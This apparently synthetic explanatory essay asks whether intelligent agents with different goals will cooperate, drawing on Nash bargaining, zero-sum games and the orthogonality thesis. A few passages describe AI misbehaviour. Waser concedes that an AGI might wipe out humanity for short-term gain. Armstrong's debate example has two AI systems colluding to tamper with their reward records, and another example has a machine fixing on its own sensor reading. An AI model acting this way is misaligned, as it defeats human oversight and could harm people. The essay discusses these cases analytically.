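# Does greater intelligence make agents with different goals cooperate? How preferences decide when cooperation benefits everyone

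## The claim that intelligent agents will cooperate

Moral philosophers and game theorists ask whether intelligence leads agents to cooperate, and the question has more recently entered debates about artificial intelligence. Cooperation often benefits those who take part. Traders gain from exchange, neighbours gain from sharing tools, and anyone who fails to see this misses out on such gains. Some people infer that sufficiently intelligent agents, whatever they want, would recognise these benefits and work together for a common goal. Others answer that intelligence helps an agent obtain gains from cooperation only where there are gains to obtain, and that this depends on what the agents want, what they can do and how much power each has over the others.

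### Terms

Both sides use some ordinary words in narrow senses.

An *agent* is anything that chooses its actions to bring about particular outcomes. For example, a commuter who takes the bus, but cycles when the bus doesn't come, is an agent with the goal of getting to work.

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. For example, if a woman works extra shifts to buy a violin so that she can play music, playing music is her final goal, and the money and the violin are instrumental.

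A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. If a diner's utilities are 10 for pizza, 6 for soup and 0 for no dinner, he will choose the soup over a coin toss between pizza and no dinner, because the toss is worth 5 on average.

*Intelligence* here means skill at achieving whatever final goals one has, across many situations. For example, a good navigator can find a fast route whether the driver is going to a wedding or a burglary.

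*Cooperation* means that agents coordinate their actions so that each gets more of what it wants than it would otherwise. Two neighbours who buy a lawnmower together cooperate, even if each cares only about his own lawn. If each also began to mow whichever lawn on the street most needed it, they would have a *shared overgoal*, a single goal that agents with different final goals all come to serve. Neighbours can share a lawnmower without adopting such a goal.

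### The four steps

The full claim is a chain:

1. Intelligent agents recognise gains from cooperation.
2. They act to obtain those gains.
3. They do this with everyone.
4. They end up serving a shared overgoal.

The argument fails at its first step if no joint arrangement would benefit every party, because the agents then have no gain to recognise. Whether such an arrangement exists depends on their preferences and options. Acting on a gain is harder than recognising it, since the parties have to trust each other and agree on a split. Greater skill could plausibly help most at this step, and experiments with people and AI systems provide some evidence about it. Extending the claim to everyone is difficult because some agents want others to lose, and some potential partners are too weak to offer much. The overgoal requires a further argument that making deals changes which goals agents pursue.

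### The argument from forgone gains

In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (October 2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel tried to reconstruct an argument made by the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that warned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. He could not find the argument clearly stated anywhere. In his reconstruction, anyone who builds an advanced AGI without a proof that it is friendly to people will probably set off very fast growth in its abilities. The likely result is a superhuman system whose makeup does not fit human values well enough for people to survive. Goertzel thought the conclusion followed from the premises, but he did not accept the premises.

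The essay started a long discussion on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. One participant said it was obviously true that possible minds include every combination of intelligence and empathy. Another, apparently the AI researcher Mark Waser, thought this was neither obvious nor true. He argued that an agent beyond some level of intelligence must have empathy, because the consequences of lacking it are too severe.

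Waser answered that the consequences would be severe for the AGI, because of the opportunities it would miss. He was not referring to punishment by people, since he thought humanity could not do enough to hurt a sufficiently powerful system. In his view, dealings with people are a positive-sum game, one in which the parties' total gains exceed their total losses, and the game could go on forever. An agent that gave it up for a quick, finite profit would be making a very poor trade. When asked how much empathy he had for a bacterium, Waser said none, because he could play no positive-sum games with one.

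That last answer makes concern for others depend on whether they have something to offer, which limits the idea that intelligent agents would cooperate with everyone. Several replies made this point about a very powerful system and much weaker people.

Waser gave no formula, but the comparison he had in mind is easy to write down. Suppose cooperation brings an agent *c* units of utility in every period, for ever. Breaking it off brings a single gain *g* now, and then *s* in each later period from whatever the agent does alone. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the agent gives to each period relative to the one before, so that a patient agent has a δ close to 1. Cooperation is then worth *c*/(1 − δ), and breaking it off is worth *g* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). Multiply both by 1 − δ, and the agent does better to cooperate when

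*c* > (1 − δ)*g* + δ*s*.

If *c* is 3, *g* is 100 and *s* is 2, then with δ at 0.9 the right-hand side is 11.8, and the agent grabs the 100. With δ at 0.99 it is 2.98, and the agent cooperates. This is Waser's case, and he did claim that in nature greater intelligence goes with a better grip on the long term. But if *s* is 4, the right-hand side is 4.96 even with δ at 0.99, and more patience can't bring it below 4, which is still more than *c*. For a very patient agent, the one-off gain hardly matters, and the choice depends on whether *c*, what it gets with its partners, is greater than *s*, what it gets without them. By comparing an endless game with a finite profit, Waser in effect set *s* to zero. But an agent that could use the same land and materials for its own purposes indefinitely has an endless stream of benefits whether or not it cooperates.

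Waser partly conceded this. He wrote that if an agent needed the short-term gain badly enough and did not have preserving humanity as a goal, the intelligent thing to do would be to take the gain and wipe out humanity. But he doubted that a superintelligent system would ever get itself into that position.

Waser also tried to make cooperation part of the definition of intelligence. He argued that an agent that passes up these gains does worse than it could, and is to that extent less intelligent. This argument works only if the gains would serve the agent's goals. As another commenter noted, the definition Waser relied on doesn't specify what an agent's goals are, so a very capable agent could still be a villain.

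Critics brought up psychopaths, who lack empathy and often get by. Waser replied that psychopaths are less intelligent than the agents he had in mind, and that human lives are too short for the losses to add up. Another remark in the thread seems more telling: society makes no effort to eliminate psychopaths who understand that cooperating is in their own interest.

Waser did not distinguish empathy from cooperation. Empathy is caring about others for their own sake, while cooperation needs only an interest in the results.

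In a separate post, Waser also proposed that everyone should share an overgoal, which is to maximise the fulfilment of all conscious and willed goals, counting other people's goals equally with their own. His argument starts with an agent that has its own goals. The agent recognises that it is by nature a social creature, and that its community does best by promoting everyone's goals and punishing those who do not, if only by refusing to help them. It therefore behaves ethically to get assistance and avoid interference.

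This route to cooperation leaves the agent's goals unchanged. The agent has a reason to treat others well if they can help or hinder it, or if the community is watching how it treats them, but it has no reason yet to count a powerless stranger's goals equally with its own when nobody is looking. The route also starts from a social nature, which people have but an artificial agent may lack.

A later series of essays expresses similar hopes. *Morality as Cooperation Part I* traces the growth of human moral concern, along with laws, courts and treaties that settle conflicts, and asks whether human morality is a quirk of primate evolution or whether universal moral values exist. *Morality as Cooperation Part III* assumes that cooperation is a positive-sum game, but lists tribalism, in which the universal group splinters into smaller ones, among the ways the scheme could fail. Members of each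 small group might still cooperate very well with one another, so cooperation with some partners is weak evidence for cooperation with all.

### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known argument against expecting intelligence to produce good goals is in *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012). His *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A search for effective plans can serve any purpose, so a highly intelligent machine could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on an island or calculating the digits of pi.

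Bostrom allows that a very simple system may not have the memory for a very complex goal, and that a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also distinguishes intelligence from rationality, because some philosophers define rationality to include good values. His example, from Derek Parfit, is a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. This exception may be irrational, but the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning, which is what Bostrom means by intelligence.

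The distinction helps answer Waser's question to his critics about whether possible minds also include every combination of intelligence and effectiveness. They do not, because intelligence in this sense is effectiveness. Intelligence would likewise require empathy only if agents needed empathy to be effective at every goal, which is the point in dispute.

Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a restricted version of the orthogonality thesis. He says the original is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence ("I want to be much less efficient!") and others would take planets' worth of material to write down. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. For agents that people could actually build, he makes only the weaker claim that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint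 on the final goal.

Armstrong argues against *convergence*, the idea that all superintelligent systems of human design would have one of a small set of goals. This idea bears on whether such systems would share an overgoal. He cites an earlier paper by Waser for the view that certain moralities are attractors towards which AI systems will tend. Armstrong's main argument against convergence is that designers would try to prevent it. Suppose someone wants a goal G and can build a superintelligent system. A system that drifted away from G would serve G less well, so a designer who suspected such a drift would work to prevent it. A system improving itself would have the same reason to keep G. Convergence would require these efforts to fail for the vast majority of goals, even when the designers saw the problem coming.

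Armstrong allows that designers may put the wrong goals into their machines, but their mistakes would more naturally lead to many different goals than to a few. He also argues that if people could build a machine that accurately answered questions about the consequences of actions, they could attach it to a human-level AI with goal G. The AI would use it to find out what each action would lead to, then choose the action that best served G. Together they would amount to a superintelligent agent with that goal.

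### The objection from philosophical ability

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, objected to the designer argument in comments on a draft of *General purpose intelligence* that Armstrong had posted on LessWrong. Dai suggested that an agent might need "philosophical ability", a capacity to solve confusing problems that resist formal treatment, to improve itself beyond some threshold. The same ability might reliably lead an agent to decide that one particular goal is the right one. All agents past the threshold would then have that goal, whatever their designers had wanted. Dai thought people didn't know enough about the nature of philosophy to rule this out.

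Armstrong agreed, but answered that one would need just as much knowledge to call the possibility likely. He had meant to show that convergence was very unlikely, not impossible. He then asked what in Dai's story would cause the convergence. If "philosophical ability" were replaced with "mathematical ability", hardly anyone would expect that ability to bring all agents to the same goal.

Dai answered that how one ought to make decisions and what one ought to want are both questions about "ought", and that among the minds we know, those that can reason philosophically about the first also tend to reason about the second. Philosophers dislike arbitrariness, so an ideal one might discard every goal except, say, seeking pleasure and avoiding pain. Another commenter asked why an agent with a definite goal would give it up for being arbitrary, since doing so would not help achieve it. The reply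 was that people may not have such definite goals, and may need philosophy to acquire them.

So Dai's objection applies most strongly to agents whose goals are still unsettled, and it gives a reason to be less confident than Armstrong was. It gives little support to the claim about cooperation, because Dai's agents would converge through reflection, not through gains from trade, and the goal they reached might have nothing to do with fulfilling other agents' goals.

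### Cooperation between agents that keep their own goals

Even if the orthogonality thesis is true, it does not settle whether intelligent agents will cooperate, because it concerns final goals and agents can cooperate purely as a means to those goals. Armstrong himself says that agents with all sorts of final goals would generally benefit from being able to cooperate with others of similar ability. He adds that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once doing so no longer served its purpose.

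The agent that counts sand wants access to a beach, and the agent that calculates pi wants computers and electricity. If each controls something the other needs, they can trade without changing what either cares about. But a deal may also give an agent reason to add a final goal. Bostrom points out that an agent might miss out on good deals because partners don't trust it, so it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others verify that it had done so. Final goals can therefore change when agents bargain, though an agent that keeps its promises may still be far from serving everyone's goals equally.

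The thesis also allows pairs of agents that are much less likely to cooperate. Armstrong describes an "anti-agent", whose only goal is to frustrate the goals of one other agent, and he thinks vengeful people already come close to this. If the target wants something exactly as much as the anti-agent wants to deny it, no agreement can make both better off than they would be without one, so neither could find such an agreement, however intelligent it is.

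## When cooperation benefits every party

Few pairs of agents are as hostile as an anti-agent and its target, but even much less hostile agents can have no deal worth making. The reason may be the options available to them rather than what they want.

### The no-deal outcome and mutual gain

Suppose two farmers, Rosa and Tom, work neighbouring fields. Each waters their crops from their own tank and gets a utility of 4 from the harvest. This outcome is written (4, 4), with Rosa's utility first. If they built a reservoir together instead, Rosa would get 6 and Tom 5. The outcomes they could bring about, alone or together, form their *feasible set*, which here contains (4, 4) and (6, 5). The *no-deal outcome*, which game theorists call the disagreement point, is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Here it is (4, 4).

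The reservoir offers a *mutual gain*, which makes every party better off than no deal would. A *Pareto improvement* makes at least one party better off and none worse off. If the reservoir gave (6, 4), it would be a Pareto improvement on no deal but not a mutual gain. Tom would lose nothing by helping, but he would have no reason of his own to help. The argument that agents will cooperate because they benefit therefore requires a mutual gain.

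The mathematician John Nash introduced this way of describing a negotiation in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He considered two people who could collaborate to their mutual benefit in more than one way, and asked how much each should expect to get. He assumed that both are highly rational, are equally good at bargaining, and know each other's preferences, and that neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Under that last assumption, Tom can turn down the reservoir and still have his 4.

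In Nash's example, Bill and Jack have goods to swap but no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, worth 12 to him in total. Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat, worth 6 to him in total. The pen is worth 10 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. Under Nash's solution, Bill hands over everything except the box, and Jack hands over everything except the hat. Bill ends up with goods worth 24 to him, and Jack with goods worth 11 to him. They produce nothing new, so the whole gain comes from their valuing the same objects differently. Different preferences can therefore be the reason two people benefit from cooperating.

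Under Nash's rule, the parties choose the deal with the highest product of their two gains. In that deal, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. Bill gives up the ball even though it is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack, because if he kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4 and the product would fall to 56. Nash derived the rule from a few conditions on a fair bargain, including that the parties should not settle on a deal if another would be better for both, and that they should gain equally if their positions are symmetrical.

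The rule doesn't require anyone to compare Bill's satisfaction with Jack's. Multiplying all the numbers in a utility function by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the preferences it describes. Nash used this freedom to set the no-deal outcome at zero for both parties. Rosa and Tom's no-deal outcome then changes from (4, 4) to (0, 0), and the reservoir becomes (2, 1). Multiplying Tom's numbers by 100 would change the reservoir to (2, 100), but this wouldn't mean that Tom gains more than Rosa. Both would still prefer the reservoir to no deal.

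Nash also counted lotteries among the possible agreements. Suppose the farmers can't build a reservoir, but can afford one well. On Rosa's land it would give (9, 2), and on Tom's land (2, 9). Neither location is better than (4, 4) for both of them. But if they toss a coin to choose the location, each gets 5.5 on average, so both should agree to the toss, even though the loser will get only 2. Including lotteries adds all the points on the straight line between any two outcomes, which is why bargaining theorists usually draw the feasible set as a solid shape rather than scattered dots.

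Nash limited his theory to cases in which both people could gain, and worked out how rational bargainers would share that gain. His theory therefore can't be used to argue that rational agents will always find something to gain from each other.

### The cost of making a deal

The reservoir's payoffs of (6, 5) don't include the work of negotiating, surveying the land, and checking that neither Rosa nor Tom takes more than the agreed share of water. If this work lowers each payoff by 2, the project yields (4, 3). Rosa is then no better off than before, and Tom is worse off, so he refuses.

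Rosa might offer to take over some of Tom's costs, assuming each unit she takes on spares him one. The reservoir adds 3 units in total, 2 for her and 1 for him, but the deal costs 4. However they share the costs, at least one of them ends up worse off than without the deal, so no offer from Rosa can make it benefit them both.

When the costs are smaller, whether both farmers gain can depend on how they split them. If each bears 1.25, they get (4.75, 3.75), and Tom still refuses. But if Rosa takes on 0.5 of Tom's 1.25, they get (4.25, 4.25), and both gain. A better negotiator could save this deal by thinking of the second split. In the earlier case, the farmers would need to lower the cost of reaching and policing the agreement.

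### Why strictly opposed preferences leave nothing to gain

Two parties have *strictly opposed preferences* if whatever one prefers, the other disprefers to the same degree. In terms of utility functions, this means that

*u*₂ = *a* − *b*·*u*₁, with *b* greater than 0.

The constants *a* and *b* only adjust for the arbitrary scales of the two utilities. The proof that such parties cannot both gain takes four steps.

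1. Let *d* be the no-deal outcome and *x* any other outcome. Then *u*₂(*x*) = *a* − *b*·*u*₁(*x*), and *u*₂(*d*) = *a* − *b*·*u*₁(*d*).
2. Subtract the second equation from the first: *u*₂(*x*) − *u*₂(*d*) = −*b*·[*u*₁(*x*) − *u*₁(*d*)].
3. If the first party prefers *x* to *d*, the bracket is positive. Since *b* is also positive, the right-hand side is negative, so the second party prefers *d* to *x*.
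4. If the second party prefers *x*, the same reasoning shows that the first prefers *d*. So no outcome *x* is better than *d* for both.

For instance, if Tom's utility is always 12 minus twice Rosa's, and both have 4 without a deal, then anything that raises Rosa to 6 lowers Tom to 0. Choosing the outcome by lottery doesn't help, because the equation also holds for average utilities as long as both parties assign the same probabilities to the results. The proof works for any no-deal outcome and doesn't depend on how clever, patient or trustworthy the parties are.

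Game theorists call such a situation a *zero-sum game*, because one can rescale the utilities so that they always add up to zero. The LessWrong post *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* argues that this name is misleading. In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails, and Alice wins if they choose the same side. If the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, the payoffs always add up to 1. Multiplying Alice's payoffs by 100 doesn't change the game, but the payoffs then add up to 100 when she wins and to 1 when Bob does. However the utilities are rescaled, the outcomes lie on a straight line that slopes downwards when plotted with Alice's utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. The post suggests the name "completely adversarial" for games in which no outcome is a Pareto improvement on any other.

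Two parties can rank all the outcomes in opposite order without being strictly opposed. Suppose that Rosa and Tom both claim a strip of land. Having the whole strip is worth 10 to either of them, sharing it is worth 7 to each, and getting none of it is worth 0. They rank the three possible results in opposite order. But if the alternative to an agreement is a lawsuit that each has an even chance of winning, each can expect only 5 from going to court, so both would rather share the land.

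The definition therefore has to cover preferences over gambles as well as over sure outcomes. When it does, complete disagreement always produces the straight-line formula. If Rosa's utility is 1 for her best outcome and 0 for her worst, then she is indifferent between any outcome *x* that she values at *p* and a lottery that gives her best outcome with probability *p* and her worst otherwise. Tom has to be indifferent too, because otherwise one of the two options would be better for him and no worse for her, and they would not be completely opposed. So his utility for *x* is *p* times his utility for Rosa's best outcome plus (1 − *p*) times his utility for her worst, and it falls in a straight line as *p* rises.

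That argument allows every possible lottery over outcomes. In many games the players can only randomise their own moves, independently of each other, so fewer lotteries are available and the result is harder to prove. Game theorists had long asserted the result, but Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou could find no proof in the literature, so they supplied two for games with a finite number of moves in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* (2009). Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser proved a more general version that also covers games with infinitely many moves in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (2024). They also note that players who rank the sure outcomes in opposite orders need not rank gambles in opposite orders.

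### Shared preferences with nothing to gain

Strictly opposed preferences rule out a mutual gain, but other preferences don't always allow one. If two parties are not strictly opposed, at least one outcome or lottery is a Pareto improvement on another, but the worse of the two need not be the no-deal outcome.

Suppose Rosa and Tom's situation has changed, and they now get (6, 5) without a deal. They could instead flood part of Rosa's land to water Tom's, which would give (3, 9), or feud and damage each other's crops, which would give (2, 2). They agree that the feud would be worst, but neither alternative is better than no deal for both of them. No lottery over these options could make Rosa better off either, because she already has the highest utility that any of them can give her.

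If the farmers were already feuding, their no-deal outcome would be (2, 2). Both would then gain from ending the feud, which would give (6, 5), or from flooding the land, which would give (3, 9). Their preferences and the three outcomes are the same as before, and only the starting point differs. So we can't tell from two agents' goals alone whether they have anything to gain from cooperating.

Two intelligent agents with very different goals might both want to avoid a war that would ruin them. If they are at peace and neither is planning an attack, they can avoid war by leaving each other alone. Their shared interest in avoiding war gives them no reason to start a project together, let alone adopt a common goal.

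A threat can change the starting point. In the peaceful case, Tom might threaten to start the feud unless Rosa lets him flood her land. If she believes him, she compares (3, 9) with (2, 2) and gives in. Both do better than they would in the feud, but Rosa gets 3 instead of the 6 she would have had if Tom had left her alone. Nash's 1950 paper excluded such cases by assuming that neither person could affect the other without consent. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats play a role.

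### What a negative benefit can mean

If parties can refuse without penalty, the best voluntary agreement can't have a negative expected benefit for anyone who takes part. An agreement needs everyone's consent, and a party who expects less from it than from no deal will refuse. At worst, the parties make no deal and the benefit is zero.

A particular deal can still have a negative benefit. With costs of 2 each, the reservoir would leave Tom with 3 instead of 4, a benefit of −1. This is a reason for him to refuse this reservoir, but not other deals with Rosa. A deal that was worth accepting can also turn out badly. Tom's 5 might be an average of 7 in wet years and 3 in dry ones. He is right to sign, but in a dry year he will be worse off than with his own tank.

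Parties can also lose by trying to reach a deal. If Tom spends 0.5 on a surveyor and the talks then fail, he ends up with 3.5. He would have stayed at home if he had known they would fail. Tom can also lose by cooperating if he has no right to refuse, as when a landlord orders the farmers to build the reservoir at (4, 3). So when people say that cooperation would harm a party, it matters whether that party could refuse.

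A voluntary deal that benefits every party can also harm people outside it. Rosa and Tom would both gain from the reservoir, but it might dry up a stream that a third farmer depends on, without anyone having asked her.

Any such judgement also needs a baseline. A commenter on *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* described two people arm-wrestling for a chocolate bar. If they would otherwise have split the bar, the contest only moves chocolate from one to the other. If they would otherwise have had none, it leaves them with more chocolate in total, and if each would have received a whole bar, it leaves them with less. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether the contest is "negative-sum" because they compare it with different alternatives. For a voluntary agreement, the relevant baseline is what happens without a deal.

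### The prisoner's dilemma

Agents sometimes miss a mutual gain that they could achieve. The standard example is the *prisoner's dilemma*, named after a story about two suspects who are each tempted to betray the other. Suppose Rosa and Tom pump water from the same underground source, and each can either hold back or overpump. Their utilities, on a new scale and with Rosa's first, are as follows.

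| | Tom holds back | Tom overpumps |
|---|---|---|
| **Rosa holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Rosa overpumps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Tom holds back, Rosa gets 3 by overpumping and 2 by holding back. If Tom overpumps, she gets 1 by overpumping and 0 by holding back. So whatever Tom does, Rosa gets more by overpumping, and the same is true for him. Without a binding agreement, they both overpump and get 1 each, although both would prefer the outcome where they both hold back and get 2 each.

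The farmers' preferences are not strictly opposed, and each would gain 1 if both cooperated. But the temptation to cheat stands in the way. Both may see that (2, 2) is better and still end up at (1, 1), because either can still gain by overpumping.

A contract could remove the temptation. Suppose anyone who overpumps has to pay a fine of 1.5 units. If Tom holds back, Rosa now gets 1.5 by overpumping and 2 by holding back. If Tom overpumps, she gets −0.5 by overpumping and 0 by holding back. Holding back is now better in both cases, and any fine above 1 would have the same effect. The farmers will want such a contract as long as drawing it up and enforcing it costs each of them less than 1. Repeated dealings can sometimes remove the temptation without a contract, because each party can punish the other later.

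A contract can't solve this problem for strictly opposed parties, because it lets parties rely on an agreement they both already want, and strictly opposed parties have no such agreement. So what might help two agents cooperate depends on why they fail to. If temptation or mistrust is in the way, better institutions may help, and perhaps greater skill too. If no outcome is better for both than no deal, better institutions or bargaining skill won't get them to agree, unless the improvement also changes their options or what happens without a deal.

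### How rare strict opposition is

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), treated pure conflict as a special case. He thought even a war would be pure conflict only if it were a war of complete extermination. In most conflicts both sides would rather avoid some kinds of damage, so they have something to bargain about. For example, a strike can ruin both the employer and the workers, and the threat of one may be enough for the workers to succeed.

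Schelling illustrated the range from opposed to identical interests with three versions of a story in which Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty are on separate trains and must each decide whether to get off at the next station. Only the payoffs differ between the versions. If Holmes wins when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins when they get off at the same one, their interests are completely opposed. If both win a prize for choosing the same station, their interests are identical. If both win by meeting, but one station pays Holmes more and another pays Moriarty more, they both want to meet but disagree about where.

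The mixed case is easy to overlook. In a preface to the 1980 edition, Schelling recalled a visit from John Strachey, a Marxist economist who had become Britain's defence minister. Strachey told him how much the book had helped his thinking. Strachey had always known that enemies could have common interests, but had thought of the conflict and the common interest as separable. He learned from the book that they could be parts of a single situation.

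Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, argued that situations of purely conflicting interest are rare. They point to a catalogue of 144 games in which two players have two moves each and rank the four outcomes from best to worst. In the overwhelming majority of these games, the players have some common interest. Their interests conflict completely only when one player's ranking is the exact reverse of the other's. Since four outcomes can be ranked in 24 ways, this is true of one game in 24, which makes 6 of the 144, or about 4 per cent. Even in those 6, the players might be able to make a deal if it can include gambles, as in the dispute over the strip of land.

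The count shows that complete opposition requires a very particular arrangement of preferences, but it doesn't measure how often people or machines face it. The catalogue gives every arrangement the same weight, whereas real conflicts arise from scarcity, history and sometimes hatred. The count also includes any game with some common interest, which doesn't guarantee a deal. Rosa and Tom both disliked the feud but still had no deal to make. So the rarity of complete opposition in the catalogue is weaker evidence for cooperation than it first appears.

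Dafoe and colleagues add that pure conflict occurs almost only between two parties. When a third joins, two of them can usually gain by working together, even if only against the other one. This makes cooperation more common, but the party left out may be worse off than if no one had cooperated.

Two parties who are strictly opposed on every issue may also find a deal by combining issues, as Schelling noted. Suppose Tom loses 1 unit for each unit Rosa gains on one issue, and 3 units for each unit she gains on another. Neither issue alone leaves room for agreement. But if Rosa gives up 1 unit on the second issue, Tom gains 3. In return, he lets her gain 2 on the first and loses 2 himself. Both end up 1 unit better off. They would have nothing to trade only if the rate of exchange were the same on every issue, which would be a strange coincidence because most people want many things. Schelling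 added that bribes and threats can have a similar effect, because they bring in outcomes that lie off the straight line.

Two agents designed to be strictly opposed may still gain by cooperating. Stuart Armstrong gave an example in a post in the Alignment Forum's *Symbol Grounding* collection. Two AI systems debate before a human judge, and the winner gets a reward of +1 and the loser −1. This game is zero-sum only as long as neither system can tamper with the scoring. Some machine has to record the rewards, and if the systems want high recorded rewards, they could break into it together and give themselves +1 each, or a vastly larger number.

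A reader answered that such a game is easy to design if one assumes that nothing can corrupt the reward signal. Another replied that this assumption avoids the hard part. A designer might want a machine to maximise the amount of blue in a room, but the machine might instead come to want a blue reading on its own sensor. If a rival machine wanted its own sensor to show no blue, the two would not conflict, because the first could put a blue filter over its sensor and the second a red one.

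Armstrong left open the possibility of strict opposition. If a designer could give one machine a goal that really refers to the blue in the room, the designer should be able to give another machine the exact opposite goal. He thought the difficulty was making a goal refer to the right thing.

Two agents with opposite goals might both expect to gain from a gamble if they have different beliefs. Suppose that a device will either add one unit of blue to the room or remove one. The machine that wants more blue thinks the device has an 80 per cent chance of adding it, so it expects an average gain of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Its rival, which wants less blue, thinks the chance is only 20 per cent. It expects the amount of blue to fall by 0.6 on average, which it counts as a gain of 0.6. Both would therefore agree to switch the device on, even though one will lose exactly what the other gains. If they learned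 more and came to agree on the probabilities, they would no longer both expect to gain, so in this case greater knowledge would end their cooperation.

Parties competing for a fixed amount of something can still prefer some of the same outcomes. People often call such contests zero-sum, even when the parties' preferences aren't strictly opposed. An election is zero-sum in power, because only one candidate can become president. But both candidates may prefer a peaceful election to a violent one, and both may prefer losing to living through a civil war. How much agents conflict over a fixed supply of land, energy or money depends on what each would do with its share.

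## Dividing resources between unrelated goals

Agents with unrelated goals can conflict simply because they need the same materials. Suppose one machine wants only paperclips and another wants only staples. Neither minds what the other makes, and with unlimited steel they could ignore each other. But there is only one unit of steel, and any steel used for staples can't be used for paperclips, so each machine has a reason to keep steel from the other.

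Suppose the paperclip maker gets a share *x* of the steel, the staple maker gets the remaining 1 − *x*, and each machine's utility equals its share. The machines are then strictly opposed over how to divide the steel, because any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. But if extra steel matters less to a machine the more it already has, both may gain from sharing.

### An even split or a fight for everything

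Suppose the machines will fight unless they make a deal, and each has a 50 per cent chance of winning all the steel. They could instead agree to take half each. Whether a machine prefers to split the steel or fight for it depends on how its utility rises with its share.

With *diminishing returns*, each extra gram adds less utility than the one before. If utility is √*x*, half the steel is worth √0.5, or about 0.71. The fight gives each machine an even chance of 1 or 0, which is worth only 0.50, so both prefer to share.

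With *constant returns*, every gram of steel adds the same amount of utility. If utility is *x*, a machine's share of the steel, then half the steel is worth 0.50, the same as fighting. Both machines are indifferent between an equal split and a fight, and no other division would make both better off than fighting.

With *increasing returns*, each extra gram adds more utility than the one before. If utility is *x*², half the steel is worth 0.25 while the fight is still worth 0.50, so both machines prefer to fight.

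Economists call these three kinds of agent risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking. The difference can come from what an agent wants or from what it can do with the resource. A machine that values every paperclip equally will still have diminishing returns to land if it mines the richest ore first. It will have increasing returns, at least initially, if it needs a large factory before it can make any paperclips.

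*Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Brian Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk (a research group concerned with future suffering), describes a hypothetical agent whose values make it prefer a gamble to an even split. The agent thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, so a 50 per cent chance of using all the matter in the universe for one brain is worth twice as much to it as a guarantee of half the matter. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare, but he doesn't rule them out.

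### When fighting destroys part of the resource

So far the fight has destroyed nothing, which is unrealistic. Suppose instead that it destroys 20 per cent of the steel, so the winner gets 0.8. The table shows what each option is worth to a machine on average. The numbers can be compared only within a row, because each row uses a different utility function.

| Utility of a share *x* | Even split | Fight with no damage | Fight that destroys 20% | Peaceful coin toss for everything |
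|---|---|---|---|---|
| √*x* | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| *x* | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| *x*² | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

The damage gives machines with constant returns a reason to share, because half the steel is now worth more to them than fighting. Machines with increasing returns still prefer to fight, because fighting has an expected value of 0.32 and half the steel is worth only 0.25. They would prefer an even split only if the fight destroyed more than about 29 per cent of the steel.

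But tossing a coin and giving all the steel, undamaged, to the winner is better for both agents than either option. It is worth 0.50 to each of them. The fight was in effect a lottery that wasted a fifth of the prize, and the coin toss avoids that waste. So two agents who would both reject an even split may still have a deal that benefits both.

But the coin toss is harder to enforce. The machine that loses has nothing and could expect 0.32 from a fight, so it will keep its word only if something prevents it from fighting or if it values keeping promises. Two machines with diminishing returns don't have this problem after an even split. Each has 0.71 and would expect only 0.45 from a fight, so neither wants to start one as long as the odds stay even.

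### Other ways to gain

Agents can also gain because they want different parts of what they are dividing. Tomasik imagines paperclip makers who need planets for iron and carbon, and rivals who need stars to power simulations of flourishing lives. Suppose all the planets are worth 0.8 to the paperclip maker and all the stars 0.2, while its rival values them the other way round. Each gets 0.50 if they split everything in half, but 0.80 if the paperclip maker takes the planets and its rival takes the stars. Both gain even though they have constant returns and therefore don't mind risk.

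Agents can also both gain by dividing resources according to place or time. If one agent wants resources near its home and the other is indifferent to distance, the second can accept a larger but more distant share. An impatient agent can use a resource first in exchange for leaving more of it for a patient one.

Different attitudes to risk can also let both sides gain from a deal. Suppose the paperclip maker's utility is √*x* and the staple maker's is *x*², where *x* is the agent's share of the steel, and a fight would do no damage. The paperclip maker will accept anything above a quarter of the steel to avoid the fight. If it takes 27 per cent, its utility is 0.52 and the staple maker's is 0.53. Both exceed the 0.50 each would expect from fighting, even though the staple maker likes gambling. Tomasik compares such deals to insurance, where people pay to avoid a risk that the insurance company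 hardly minds, and both sides benefit.

Different beliefs can make both sides expect to gain, as with the device that added or removed blue. But disagreement about who would win a fight makes a deal harder. Suppose both machines have constant returns and a fight would destroy 20 per cent of the steel. If each thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, it expects to get 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the steel by fighting, so an even split is better for both. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance, it expects 0.56, and no division can give both that much. Tomasik cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that two states with perfect information should always prefer negotiating to fighting.

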